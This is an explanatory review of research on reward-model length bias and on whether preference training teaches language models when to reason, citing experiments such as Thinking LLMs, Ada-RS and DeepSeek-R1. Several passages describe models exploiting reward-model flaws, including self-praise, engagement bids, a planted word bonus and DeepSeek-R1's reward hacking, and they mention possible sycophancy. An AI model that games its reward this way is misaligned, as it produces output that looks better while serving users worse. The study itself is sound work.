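In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and in some cases fell slightly.

If other reward models have a similar curve, length bias would affect whether a model shows any working more than how much it shows. Expanding a one-line answer into a short derivation raises the reward sharply, while extending a 300-token solution to 400 tokens barely changes it.

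Zhao and colleagues then retrained the reward model to keep its scores uncorrelated with the network's predictions. After DPO with the new reward, Qwen2.5-7B's responses averaged 174 tokens, compared with 254 with the ordinary reward, and its length-controlled win rate was 62.2% instead of 58.6%. The reward model's accuracy fell from 80.7% to 73.6% when people had preferred the longer response and rose from 56.9% to 65.7% when they had preferred the shorter one. The researchers acknowledge that people may have good reasons to like detailed answers, so the right correlation with length might not be zero.

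Newer reward models may have less of this bias to begin with. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a different length correction, which worked most clearly on an older, strongly length-biased reward model from OpenAssistant. According to the paper, the other reward models in the test had been trained to avoid length bias.

### Training on rewritten pairs

The other main approach gives the reward model examples in which length and content vary separately. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) uses rewriting to produce such examples, much as the RATE protocol uses it for measurement.

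Suppose a reward model prefers a long response A to a shorter response B. A language model then rewrites A at B's length while trying to keep its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B, the change in length has reversed the preference. The researchers tried several rewrites of each pair and labelled the pair as biased if more than half of the comparisons reversed. By this measure, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%) were biased. They had selected pairs in which the preferred response was longer, so the rate in ordinary data is probably lower.

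They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the shortened A. They also added pairs of equal length, in which the model should prefer an original response to a version with worse content.

A model trained by PPO with the new reward wrote responses averaging 1,118 characters, compared with 2,048 for one trained with the original reward. Its win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.5% for the other model, and its length-controlled win rate was 37.2%, compared with 19.0%. Much of the text in the longer responses evidently did not improve them, at least by the AI judge's ratings.

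The correction may have harmed the reward model's general performance, although the paper concludes that it did not. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the corrected model scored between 49% and 53% in every category, about what guessing would achieve. The original model's average was slightly lower, but it had scored 72% on chat. On the maths questions of a harder version of the benchmark, accuracy fell from 35.0% to 24.4% after the correction.

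The corrected model also stopped favouring long responses, but it did not learn to identify when a short one was better. When people had preferred a much shorter response, the correction raised its accuracy from 25% to 49%, which is still no better than chance. The gains in win rate may therefore come mainly from no longer rewarding padding.

We might expect the fall on maths if length had been a useful clue there, with longer solutions more likely to contain real working. The rewriting could also have contributed. If shortening a solution removed steps but kept its conclusion, the reward model would have learned to give those steps no credit. An automatic filter checked that each rewrite kept the original meaning, but a solution without its steps might have passed.

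Length bias can also affect the scoring of the reasoning itself. *CoLD* (2025) found that reward models that score each step of a maths solution gave higher scores to longer versions of a step, even when the meaning was the same. After debiasing, the scores for the two versions were much closer.

### When removing one bias feeds another

Length, confidence, format and quality tend to be correlated in a model's responses, so changing the reward for one can change the others. Lamparth and colleagues call the harmful version of this "reward bias substitution". A correction reduces the bias it targets, but training then favours another feature that the rater overvalues, and the quality of the responses stays the same or falls.

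Their simplest mathematical case assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's responses. If each feature has a standard deviation of one, removing the reward for length changes the average of another feature $j$ by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{w\,\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where $w$ is the weight that the reward gave to length and $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and feature $j$ in the starting model. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and β is 1. If shorter responses tend to sound more confident, with a correlation of −0.4, removing the length reward raises confidence by 0.2 standard deviations. If longer responses tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.3, accuracy falls by 0.15.

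The formula does not include the reward's weight on confidence, so in this case confidence would rise even if that weight were zero, because confident responses tend to be short. A shift in another feature after a correction is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned to exploit a new bias.

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, subtracting up to 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

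| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift.

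The paper's explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models give high scores to the confident answers that remain. That may be right, but the rise in confidence is small next to the 15-point fall in accuracy. The penalty may also have removed useful steps, such as recalling related facts before answering. The paper does not report whether the model recalled fewer facts.

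The researchers examined 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length might encourage sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, however, measured sycophancy did not change significantly.

A reward model studied by Zhang and colleagues may be an example from before the idea had a name. Its developers made it by retraining FsfairX on data designed to remove several biases. After the retraining, the preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

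Standard tests of reward models cannot detect this problem because they score a fixed set of responses, not what a trained model writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction can succeed without substitution with one starting model and cause substitution with another, even though its results on any such test are identical. They also reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias and found that none had measured enough other features in the trained model to rule out substitution.

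Correcting more biases at once helps only with the ones the developer thought of. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five biases by adjusting selected neurons in the reward model, with a separate setting for each. A model trained with that reward model could still exploit any other bias it has.

### Reasoning that survives a length correction

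A perfect length correction sets $D_{\text{length}}$ to zero in the formula for the advantage of reasoning, but leaves $D_{\text{format}}$ and $D_{\text{look}}$ unchanged. Suppose reasoning brings no gain on some prompt, but earns 0.6 points for length and 0.4 for its numbered steps. With β = 0.5, a model that started out reasoning 20% of the time would reach 65% without the correction and 36% with it. Someone who assumed length was the only bias would attribute the remaining increase, from 20% to 36%, to a learned judgement about when to reason, even though all of it came from format.

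Visible reasoning could easily survive a length penalty because it can be short. In the hiring experiment, brief reasoning increased people's agreement with the AI about as much as extensive reasoning did. A length penalty could teach a model to replace a long derivation with a few confident, numbered lines that keep most of the appearance of reasoning.

A correction for length or formatting bias can also go too far and remove credit for accuracy, which can make useful reasoning rarer. Even a simple length control, like the one *Thinking LLMs* used to choose its training pairs, carries this risk.

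A brief search found no study that measured how often a model reasons before and after debiasing. The studies above report response length, win rate and sometimes accuracy. Those figures would not show whether a model whose responses shrink by a third has stopped reasoning on easy questions or still reasons on all the same questions in fewer words. The models that Lamparth and colleagues trained would be good ones to test, since their accuracy on open-ended questions fell so sharply. Counting how many of their responses work towards an answer before stating it, with and without the penalty, would show whether the models had stopped reasoning where they needed to.

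## Does preference training still favour reasoning that the rater cannot see?

Even with a correction for length, a rater can still reward the appearance of reasoning. If the reasoning is hidden from the rater, it can improve the rating only by making the answer more accurate or more pleasing.

Two experiments trained models this way on ordinary chat. *Thinking LLMs*, the source of the smallest-dog example, used repeated rounds of DPO, while Bhaskar and colleagues mainly used reinforcement learning.

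### Training on the answers alone

The method in *Thinking LLMs* is called Thought Preference Optimization. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already followed instructions, and trained it in rounds of 5,000 new prompts:

1. Tell the model to write its thoughts and then its response, and sample eight outputs for each prompt.
2. Remove the thoughts and have a judge score the eight answers. The main judge was a reward model called ArmoRM.
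3. Subtract a penalty for long answers.
4. Take the outputs with the highest and lowest adjusted scores, put their thoughts back, and train the model on that pair with DPO.
5. Repeat with the new model, for up to four rounds.

A thought therefore gets credit when the answer after it wins, although the judge never reads the thought. The length penalty is

$$s_k \leftarrow N(s_k) - \rho\, N(l_k), \qquad N(v_k) = \frac{v_k - \text{mean}(v)}{\text{std}(v)}$$

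where $s_k$ is the score of answer $k$, $l_k$ is its length, and the mean and standard deviation are over the eight answers to the same prompt. Suppose ρ is 0.5. An answer that is one standard deviation above average in score and two above average in length ends up with 0, and loses to an answer of average length whose score is 0.6 above average. The researchers used the smallest ρ at which the winning answers were, on average, no longer than the losing ones. Without the penalty, one round of training made a model's direct answers about 15% longer.

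They tried two prompts for eliciting thoughts. The generic prompt left the content open, while the specific one asked for a draft answer and an evaluation of it. A comparison model had the same starting point, judge and training, but answered directly. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Round | Direct answers | Generic thoughts | Specific thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% | 17.3% | 16.4% |
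| 1 | 37.6% | 32.8% | 31.0% |
| 2 | 41.1% | 43.0% | 44.9% |
| 3 | 45.2% | 47.0% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 48.4% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

Before training, asking for thoughts made the answers worse. Bhaskar and colleagues found the same in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, whose win rate fell from 42.0% to 21.8% when they told it to think first. *Thinking LLMs* attributes the drop to the model's earlier training, which had optimised it to respond directly. That fits the imitation explanation, since the model did best in the format it had copied.

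Training reversed the order, and the best model with thoughts reached 52.5%, compared with 48.4% for the best model without them. A preference for visible reasoning cannot directly explain this, because neither the training judge nor the benchmark judge saw the thoughts.

Longer answers probably don't explain the result either. After one round, answers that followed a thought averaged 1,430 to 1,640 characters, depending on the prompt, while direct answers averaged 2,790. The paper reports that neither kind of answer got much longer during training.

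The size of the advantage is less certain. The 52.5% win rate comes from the third round, and by the fourth the lead shrank to 2.4 points. AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts, so each win rate could have a standard error of nearly two points. But models with thoughts also finished ahead on AlpacaEval when the researchers changed the training prompts and the judge, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

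Results on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, were mixed. The model with specific thoughts reached a win rate of 37.3%, compared with 33.0% for direct answers. With generic thoughts, the best round scored below the best direct-answer round in two of three setups. In one of those two, a large language model judged pairs of answers during training, and the win rate with thoughts fell from 30.6% to 24.3% over the last two rounds while the rate for direct answers stayed at about 33%.

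The Arena-Hard figures had no length adjustment, so a judge with length bias might have marked down the shorter answers that followed thoughts. AlpacaEval's adjustment would have removed that disadvantage. But the two benchmarks also use different prompts, and the paper does not test this explanation.

### What the hidden thoughts were for

Over four rounds, thoughts shrank by 61% under the generic prompt, from 815 characters to 314, and by 30% under the specific prompt, from 2,125 to 1,494. If the judge had read the thoughts and scored longer ones higher, training would have favoured long thoughts. But the judge saw only the answers, so training rewarded text in a thought only if it improved the answer's score, and much of the original text probably did not.

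Hiding the reasoning from the rater does not always shorten it. One model trained by Bhaskar and colleagues wrote longer thoughts as training went on, although the reward model scored only its answers. That growth need not reflect a preference for reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that rewarding a model only for correct final answers moved it towards the kind of response it wrote in its thinking mode.

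The maths results suggest that the thoughts in *Thinking LLMs* were not mainly for calculation. The researchers tested the models on GSM8K with the ordinary prompt, which allows working in the answer, and again with an instruction to output only the number:

| Model | Ordinary prompt: before | Ordinary prompt: after | Number only: before | Number only: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers | 79.2% | 77.6% | 69.7% | 51.3% |
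| Generic thoughts | 77.1% | 78.5% | 57.2% | 10.2% |
| Specific thoughts | 77.1% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 43.4% |

The paper gives only one starting figure for models with thoughts. The direct model in this test also had different training prompts and a different judge from the other two, so small differences between the rows mean little.

Accuracy with generic thoughts fell to 10.2% on the number-only test, even though hidden thoughts should have been an advantage there, because the model could do the sum in them before giving the result. A model that had learned to reason wherever reasoning improves its answers would have done that. The model still did well when it could write its working in the answer, so it had not forgotten the maths. It had apparently learned to use its short thoughts for something else, such as planning what the answer should cover.

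Preference training gave the model little incentive to learn to use hidden reasoning for maths. Only 2.2% of the training prompts were about maths, and a judge that scores general chat may miss arithmetic errors. *Thinking LLMs* therefore describes its setup as unsuited to maths. Still, the result shows a model can learn to benefit from hidden reasoning on chat without learning to use it for arithmetic.

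Thought length varied in a similar way. Thoughts were among the longest for research, art and writing, and among the shortest for maths, conversation and general knowledge. If thoughts were longer where they improved correctness more, we would expect those for maths to be among the longest. But the model could do its maths in the answer, which made a long thought less necessary.

The researchers also sorted new prompts into 20 categories and had GPT-4 compare answers from the models with and without thoughts. Thoughts helped in some unexpected categories, including marketing, health and translation. They also helped in maths, according to GPT-4, although the same kind of model had become less accurate on GSM8K. Both results can be true because the two sets of maths questions differ, but the mismatch is a reason to be careful about treating a judge's preference as a measure of correctness.

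The ranking of the categories changed a great deal with the judge and the thought prompt. A second judge also rated the model with thoughts more highly when the model had been trained on that judge's scores. Some of the benefit from thinking therefore seems to depend on the judge, although any model is likely to do better with the judge whose scores it was trained on.

### Matched models with and without thoughts

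Bhaskar and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning with Model-rewarded Thinking. They fine-tuned models on about 6,000 responses written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, each preceded by a plan. They fine-tuned the comparison models on the same responses with the plans removed. They then trained both versions with GRPO on about 7,500 prompts from real conversations, using the same reward model, Skywork, to score only the answers. For two further pairs of models, they skipped the fine-tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model.

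The table shows the average score on three chat benchmarks. One of them, WildBench, runs from −100 to 100, so averages can be negative.

| Starting model | Before RL: no thoughts | Before RL: thoughts | After RL: no thoughts | After RL: thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 7.1 | 11.5 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 18.8 | 31.0 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 18.5 | 19.4 | 35.8 | 44.0 |
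| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned | 17.1 | 21.1 | 31.8 | 39.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −28.4 | −28.7 | 9.8 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −19.8 | −20.8 | 23.5 | 29.0 |

The models with thoughts finished ahead in all six pairs, by 3.3 to 8.2 points, but preference training did not create the whole lead. In the first two pairs, the lead was larger before reinforcement learning than after it, so copying Gemini's plans had already given the models with thoughts an advantage. For the two Instruct models, the lead grew during reinforcement learning.

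The base models provide the clearest evidence that answer-only rewards can make hidden reasoning worthwhile. Thinking at first made them slightly worse, but after reinforcement learning, the models with thoughts led by 5.8 and 5.5 points. They had no example plans to copy, so imitation of fine-tuning examples cannot explain that lead, although they had presumably seen plenty of written reasoning in pretraining.

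The researchers also varied the length of the thoughts in the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model. It normally used about 260 tokens for them and scored 35.4. When they cut its thoughts off at 127 tokens, its score fell to 27.2, and when they pushed it to use more than 512 tokens, its score rose to 37.5. So its answers depended on its thoughts. But the drop probably overstates how much the thoughts helped, since 27.2 is below the 32.1 scored by the model that never had thoughts. Interrupting a model partway through a plan seems to be harmful in itself.

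The training method mattered more than the thoughts. When Bhaskar and colleagues applied Thought Preference Optimization to the same fine-tuned model, it averaged 27.0, lower than their model without thoughts.

### Why length and bullet points do not explain the advantage

For the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B pair, the researchers counted four features that a biased reward might encourage. The table shows how much each changed during reinforcement learning:

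| Change in the answers | Without thoughts | With thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +166 | +170 |
| Bullet points | +6.8 | +3.1 |
| Share that end with a bid for further engagement | +17.6 points | +23.2 points |
| Share that praise themselves | +11.4 points | +21.7 points |

A four-word difference in how much the answers grew is too small to matter. The use of bullet points grew less in the model with thoughts, so a preference for lists would have favoured the other model. Two of the three benchmarks also adjust for length or style, and WildBench scores each answer against a checklist written for its prompt.

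Since these are changes and not totals, the model with thoughts could still have ended up with longer answers if it started with longer ones. But in a small comparison, the researchers ranked both models' answers to 50 WildBench prompts without knowing which model wrote each answer. They preferred the model with thoughts 62% of the time and noticed no significant difference in length.

With only 50 prompts, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The human result agrees with the automated ones, but it would not be enough evidence on its own. It also does not rule out rater bias, since people, like AI judges, can favour a confident tone or an impressive plan.

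### Preferences that the reasoning could still exploit

Self-praise and bids for engagement grew more in the model with thoughts, and both are plausible candidates for what the reward model overvalued, but they could explain only part of the advantage. If the final difference in self-praise is the same ten points, and self-praise raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, it would add about one point to the overall win rate. The actual difference on AlpacaEval was 5.6 points. Self-praise may not even help with people, since some participants in the headline experiment distrusted an AI that claimed to have thought carefully.

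But the researchers looked for only four features. A plan can also make an answer cover more subtopics or sound more certain, and a rater might reward that even when it does not help the reader.

The model with thoughts also learned to exploit the planted bonus for the word "absolutely" sooner, although it had used the word less often before training. The model without thoughts caught up only at about step 100, and the main runs lasted 120 steps. If a preference were weaker or harder to find than this bonus, which was half a standard deviation for a single word, the model without thoughts might still have been behind when training stopped. Part of the measured advantage could therefore come from exploiting the reward sooner.

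There is more direct evidence from a run with a different reward model. The researchers replaced Skywork with ArmoRM, the main judge in *Thinking LLMs*, which they consider weaker:

| Benchmark | No thoughts: before | No thoughts: after | Thoughts: before | Thoughts: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 26.8 | 30.9 | 29.7 | 43.3 |
| WildBench | −10.6 | −10.2 | −1.6 | −5.9 |
| Creative writing | 75.2 | 71.2 | 75.1 | 63.3 |

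With thoughts, the AlpacaEval win rate rose by 13.6 points, while the scores on WildBench and creative writing fell. Bhaskar and colleagues say WildBench is harder to exploit because it uses checklists. If the answers had simply improved, we would expect the scores on both chat benchmarks to rise. The model seems to have used its thoughts partly to write answers that ArmoRM and the AlpacaEval judge both score highly.

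This affects how to interpret *Thinking LLMs*, which trained with ArmoRM and used AlpacaEval as its main measure. The result does not carry over directly, because the paper's length penalty may have prevented some of the problem and its training algorithm was different. But its four-point lead on AlpacaEval is weaker evidence of better answers than it first appears.

Hidden reasoning helped little on tests with an answer key. After reinforcement learning with Skywork, the models without thoughts scored higher in three of the four fine-tuned pairs on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Most of the differences were small. The models with thoughts scored higher in three of the four pairs on PopQA, a set of factual questions, but the one large lead, in the Llama-3.1-8B pair, had mostly arisen during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning.

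The rater-bias explanation predicts this pattern: thoughts help when a rater judges the answer but not when a program checks it. The learned-policy explanation is also consistent with it. A model without a thought section can still write its working in the answer to a maths problem, and planning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. Planning ahead may therefore help most with essays and advice. When the researchers trained the Llama-3.1-8B pair on an equal mix of chat and maths, with a program checking the maths, the model with thoughts scored 24.0% on MATH-500 and the other scored 21.4%. The gap had been larger before reinforcement learning, when they scored 18.8% and 13.0%.

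### What happens when the rater reads the thoughts

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version in which the reward model scored the thought together with the answer. Its average over all benchmarks was 36.4, compared with 42.1 when the reward model scored only the answer. On Arena-Hard the score fell from 15.9 to 9.2, while general knowledge scores hardly changed. The researchers suggest that the reward model was poorly calibrated for judging reasoning.

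This is the closest available comparison between visible and hidden reasoning, because nothing else about the training changed. The model could now also be rewarded for the thoughts themselves, but this evidently did not improve its answers. The paper does not describe those thoughts, so it is unclear whether they became longer, tidier or more like the answers the reward model scored highly.

DeepSeek hid DeepSeek-R1's reasoning for a similar reason. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the reward for helpfulness considered only the final summary, to minimise interference with the reasoning. The developers also tried to keep length out of that reward by training the reward model on 66,000 pairs in which the preferred and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the whole dataset. Like other corrections that pool all prompts, this could still leave a length bias on particular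 kinds of prompt.

However, the reasoning in DeepSeek-R1 was partly visible to raters. A separate reward for harmlessness covered both the reasoning and the summary. Another reward measured how much of the reasoning was in the intended language, because earlier versions had mixed English and Chinese. The developers report that this language reward made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance.

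The helpfulness reward damaged the model's reasoning even though it scored only the summary. In one training run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. *DeepSeek-R1* describes this as reward hacking, meaning the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model. The developers therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

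That stage raised the model's AlpacaEval win rate from 62.1% to 87.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 75.6 to 92.3, while accuracy on AIME 2024 went from 78.1% to 79.8%. The benchmark judges also saw only the summaries, to reduce length bias. The large gain on chat and small gain on maths resemble the results of the two experiments, but they are weaker evidence about thinking. The stage mixed preference rewards with verified ones, most of the training for maths was already done, and there was no matching model without thoughts.

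### A choice the models did not have

Because both experiments required a thought on every prompt, they cannot show that a model has learned when to think.

*Thinking LLMs* used training pairs in which both outputs contained thoughts, so the model could learn which thoughts to write but not whether to write any. The researchers also used outputs with formatting errors as rejected examples, to keep the thought and the answer separable. An output that went straight to the answer would presumably have counted as an error. The researchers acknowledge that direct responses might work better in some situations and that they did not test letting the model switch to them.

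A model that could choose whether to think might have stopped before it learned to think usefully. Before training, AlpacaEval win rates were 24.9% for direct answers and 17.3% for answers after a generic thought. On the Bradley-Terry scale, this puts thinking about 0.46 reward points behind. If every response within each mode had received the same reward, training with β = 0.1 would have cut the odds of thinking about a hundredfold. A model that initially thought half the time would have ended up thinking about 1% of the time.

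For the best trained models, the comparison favours thinking. Their win rates of 52.5% with thinking and 48.4% without correspond to an advantage of about 0.16 points, enough to multiply the odds of thinking by five and take a model from thinking half the time to 84%. This calculation is only suggestive, because it compares two separately trained models rather than two modes of one model. But it shows how the same answer-only reward could teach a model to skip its thoughts or to keep them, depending on how useful they were when the model was first able to choose.

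DeepSeek-R1's developers fine-tuned it on example answers that left out the reasoning for simple queries such as "hello". If the finished model greets people without reasoning first, imitating these examples is enough to explain it. The developers also report that the model still reasoned too much about some simple questions.

*Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) comes closer to the missing experiment. The model wrote responses to each prompt both with and without thoughts, and training favoured the mode with the higher average score, with a small margin in favour of direct answers. Fixed rules scored questions that had definite answers, and a reward model scored the rest. But the paper used only maths problems to measure how accurately the model chose between modes. On chat, the model could also have learned its choice from fine-tuning, where the examples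 with thoughts were maths, code and science questions and the examples with direct answers were simple queries.

More recent work suggests that comparisons alone may not teach a model to skip thinking. *Ada-RS* (2026) took a model that thinks by default and trained it to call software tools. After DPO with a simple way of choosing pairs, the model still thought on every prompt. It became selective about when to think only when the researchers filtered the training samples with a reward that also counted efficiency.

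A model that appears to skip the thought section may still be reasoning in its answer. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) warns that if correct answers receive a higher reward in the non-thinking mode, a model may learn to write the marker for that mode and then reason in the answer. An experiment on chat would therefore have to check the answers for reasoning as well as count how often the model opens a thought section.

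## Do trained models reason where reasoning helps?

A model that has learned when to reason should reason on prompts where doing so greatly improves its accuracy and answer directly elsewhere. Testing this requires measuring, on the same prompts, how often the model reasons without being told to and how much its accuracy drops when it is told not to reason.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) took both measurements on early versions of ChatGPT, using 150 puzzles modelled on the cognitive reflection test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In one puzzle, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days. Asked how long it took to fill half the cave, many people say 30 days, but the answer is 59.

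ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out its reasoning on 97% of the puzzles and ChatGPT-4 on 84%. When the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer with no explanation, both figures fell to 0%. ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy did not change significantly (a difference of 4 points, p = 0.49). ChatGPT-4's accuracy fell from 95% to 88%, and its share of trap answers rose from 0% to 10%.

ChatGPT-3.5 therefore reasoned almost every time for no measurable benefit, while ChatGPT-4 reasoned a little less often and gained more from it. But the study used only 150 puzzles, so it could easily have missed a gain of about five points for ChatGPT-3.5.

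The puzzles also follow a few patterns, and a model that has learned them doesn't need to write out the steps. An older GPT-3 model solved 12% of the doubling puzzles without reasoning, but 92% when the prompt included seven solved examples. Hanna and Corrado's proof that the best possible policy uses no thinking steps applies to such cases. ChatGPT-3.5 may have learned the patterns too, but it kept writing out the steps.

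### Where reasoning pays

In *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, each between a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for a direct answer. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 points on maths and 6.9 points on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

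The researchers found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, up to 95% of the total gain came from items where the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. They found no feature that predicted a gain on the other questions.

A model of that period was therefore roughly right to show its working on maths and answer most other questions directly. But all three explanations predict this behaviour, because maths is also where reasoning adds a lot of structured text and where fine-tuning examples usually contain worked solutions.

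For newer models, the gain on hard maths is much larger. Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking mode that users can switch off, solves 74.4% of AIME 2024 problems with thinking and 25.4% without, according to Kim and colleagues. On MATH-500, an easier set, the figures are 96.6% and 84.1%. These differences understate the value of reasoning, because Qwen3-8B could still work through problems in its answers with thinking off. Those answers averaged about 1,100 tokens on MATH-500 and 5,600 on AIME 2024.

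Newer evidence outside maths is harder to interpret. In *AdaCoT*, Lou, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one version of a ByteDance model to reason on every question and another to reason on none. The first averaged 65.0% over 15 benchmarks and the second 47.7%. The benchmarks included factual questions and instruction-following as well as maths and code, so the averages do not show which questions produced the gain.

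### Habits learned from worked examples

Reasoning without being asked may simply be a habit that the model copied during fine-tuning.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) say that three mid-sized models from 2024 often write out steps unprompted because their training data is rich in worked examples. They tested the models on GSM8K with the problem alone, and again with the phrase "Let's think step by step" at the start of the response. The phrase raised accuracy by only about two points for Mathstral, a maths model (83.8% to 86.1%), and Qwen2.5 (88.6% to 90.9%), presumably because both were already reasoning. For Llama-3.1, a general-purpose model, it raised accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4%.

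Llama-3.1 could have gained 14 points by reasoning differently, but did not do so by default. One example problem was to find how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks after a spill. Llama-3.1 began with "16 liters", worked out the correct figure of 15 partway through its explanation, and then went on to confirm 16. Reasoning that follows an answer cannot improve it, as with the answer about magnets in *A Long Way to Go*. A reward for correct answers favors putting the steps first, whereas copied habits or a rater who merely likes to see steps could produce either order.

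Mathstral also did worse when its prompt included solutions written by people. Its best score with those examples was 74.2%, compared with 83.6% when the examples were its own solutions and 83.8% with no examples. This suggests that Mathstral had learned a particular style of reasoning in training, and that examples in other styles disrupted it.

None of this shows that imitation also taught the models *when* to reason. Pushkin and colleagues did not change the training data to see whether the habit changed, and GSM8K contains only problems where reasoning helps.

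### Comparisons that did not teach a model to stop

If a model has copied a habit of reasoning too often, preference training might correct it by favouring responses that skip needless reasoning. *Ada-RS* (February 2026) tested this with Qwen3-8B, which reasons by default, in a simulated online shop where the model had to call the right software tool with the right details, such as an order number.

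Plain DPO did not make the model selective about when to reason, even though the training pairs already favoured correct responses over incorrect ones and shorter correct responses over longer ones.

The researchers then used a reward that counts the cost of thinking:

$$r = c - \alpha\, s\, t$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct tool call and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the number of sentences in the thought, and $s$ is the share of sampled responses to that prompt that were correct. The penalty for a thought of a given length is therefore larger on easier prompts. With α = 0.01, a correct response with a ten-sentence thought scores 0.90 if every sampled response was correct, and 0.95 if only half were.

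For each prompt, the model wrote three responses with thinking and three without. Adaptive rejection sampling then selects pairs of these responses, favouring those with a large difference in reward. It always keeps the pair with the largest difference and, in the main setting, keeps a pair whose difference is 0.2 smaller about 14% of the time. If some of the six responses are wrong, it mostly keeps pairs of one right and one wrong response rather than pairs that differ only in the length of the thought. The model therefore learns to skip thoughts mostly from prompts where every response was right.

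Even with this reward and this selection, DPO left the model thinking on every prompt, and its accuracy was poor. It thought less only when the researchers added a term to the loss that directly raises the probability of the winning response. They also tried the reward and the selection with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, without that term:

| Training with the cost-counting reward and sample selection | Prompts with thinking | Accuracy | Average output (tokens) |
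|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 100% | 63.8% | 452 |
| DPO with the added term | 6.1% | 89.2% | 88 |
| DAPO, α = 0.001 | 94.0% | 73.4% | 119 |
| DAPO, α = 0.005 | 4.2% | 88.0% | 82 |

DPO alone may fail because, under the formula for the odds of reasoning, training multiplies the starting odds, so a mode that the model almost never uses can remain rare. If a model skips its thought once in a million responses, multiplying the odds of skipping by 10,000 still leaves it thinking 99% of the time. The added term is essentially supervised fine-tuning on the winning responses, so the DPO model seems to have learned to skip its thoughts at least partly by imitation. *Ada-RS* reports that adding the term to plain DPO also made the model much more selective, with the reward and the pairs unchanged.

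DAPO needed no such term, but its result depended heavily on α, the penalty for thinking. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.005 cut the thinking rate from 94% to 4%.

A low thinking rate also doesn't show that a model chooses well when to think. The DPO model with the added term wrote less than one token of thought per response on average, or about 15 tokens each time it thought. The DAPO model with the higher penalty wrote about 890 tokens each time, which looks more like saving thought for hard cases. But *Ada-RS* reports only how often the models thought, not whether they thought on the calls they would otherwise have got wrong. The experiment also covered only one domain and one model size.

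### Training the choice itself

A developer can also reward the decision to reason separately from the answer. In AdaCoT, Lou and colleagues first had another model label each query as needing reasoning or not. It followed written principles about the query's complexity, its subject and how much reasoning it was likely to take. They then fine-tuned their model on responses with thoughts for the queries that needed them and with empty thought sections for the rest. Finally, they used reinforcement learning with this reward:

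$$R = R_{\text{base}} - \alpha_1 P_{\text{miss}} - \alpha_2 P_{\text{over}} - \gamma P_{\text{format}}$$

$R_{\text{base}}$ measures response quality. $P_{\text{miss}}$ is 1 if the model leaves out reasoning that the query needs, and $P_{\text{over}}$ is 1 if it reasons when it should not. The last term penalises formatting errors. A developer who wants less reasoning can raise $\alpha_2$ or lower $\alpha_1$.

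With $\alpha_1$ = 0.2 and $\alpha_2$ = 0.3, AdaCoT's model reasoned on 53.3% of the benchmark questions and scored 62.8%. Using the always-reasoning model on a random 53.3% of questions and the never-reasoning model on the rest would score about 56.9% on average. AdaCoT's model therefore seems to have reasoned on questions where reasoning helped more, although the comparison involves three separately trained models.

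This is good evidence that training can produce a useful reasoning policy, but the policy started from labels that reflected someone else's judgement about which queries need reasoning, not a measurement of how much the model itself gains from reasoning. The final stage also used a trained reward model for general queries, so a bias toward longer or tidier answers could still have influenced when the model reasons.

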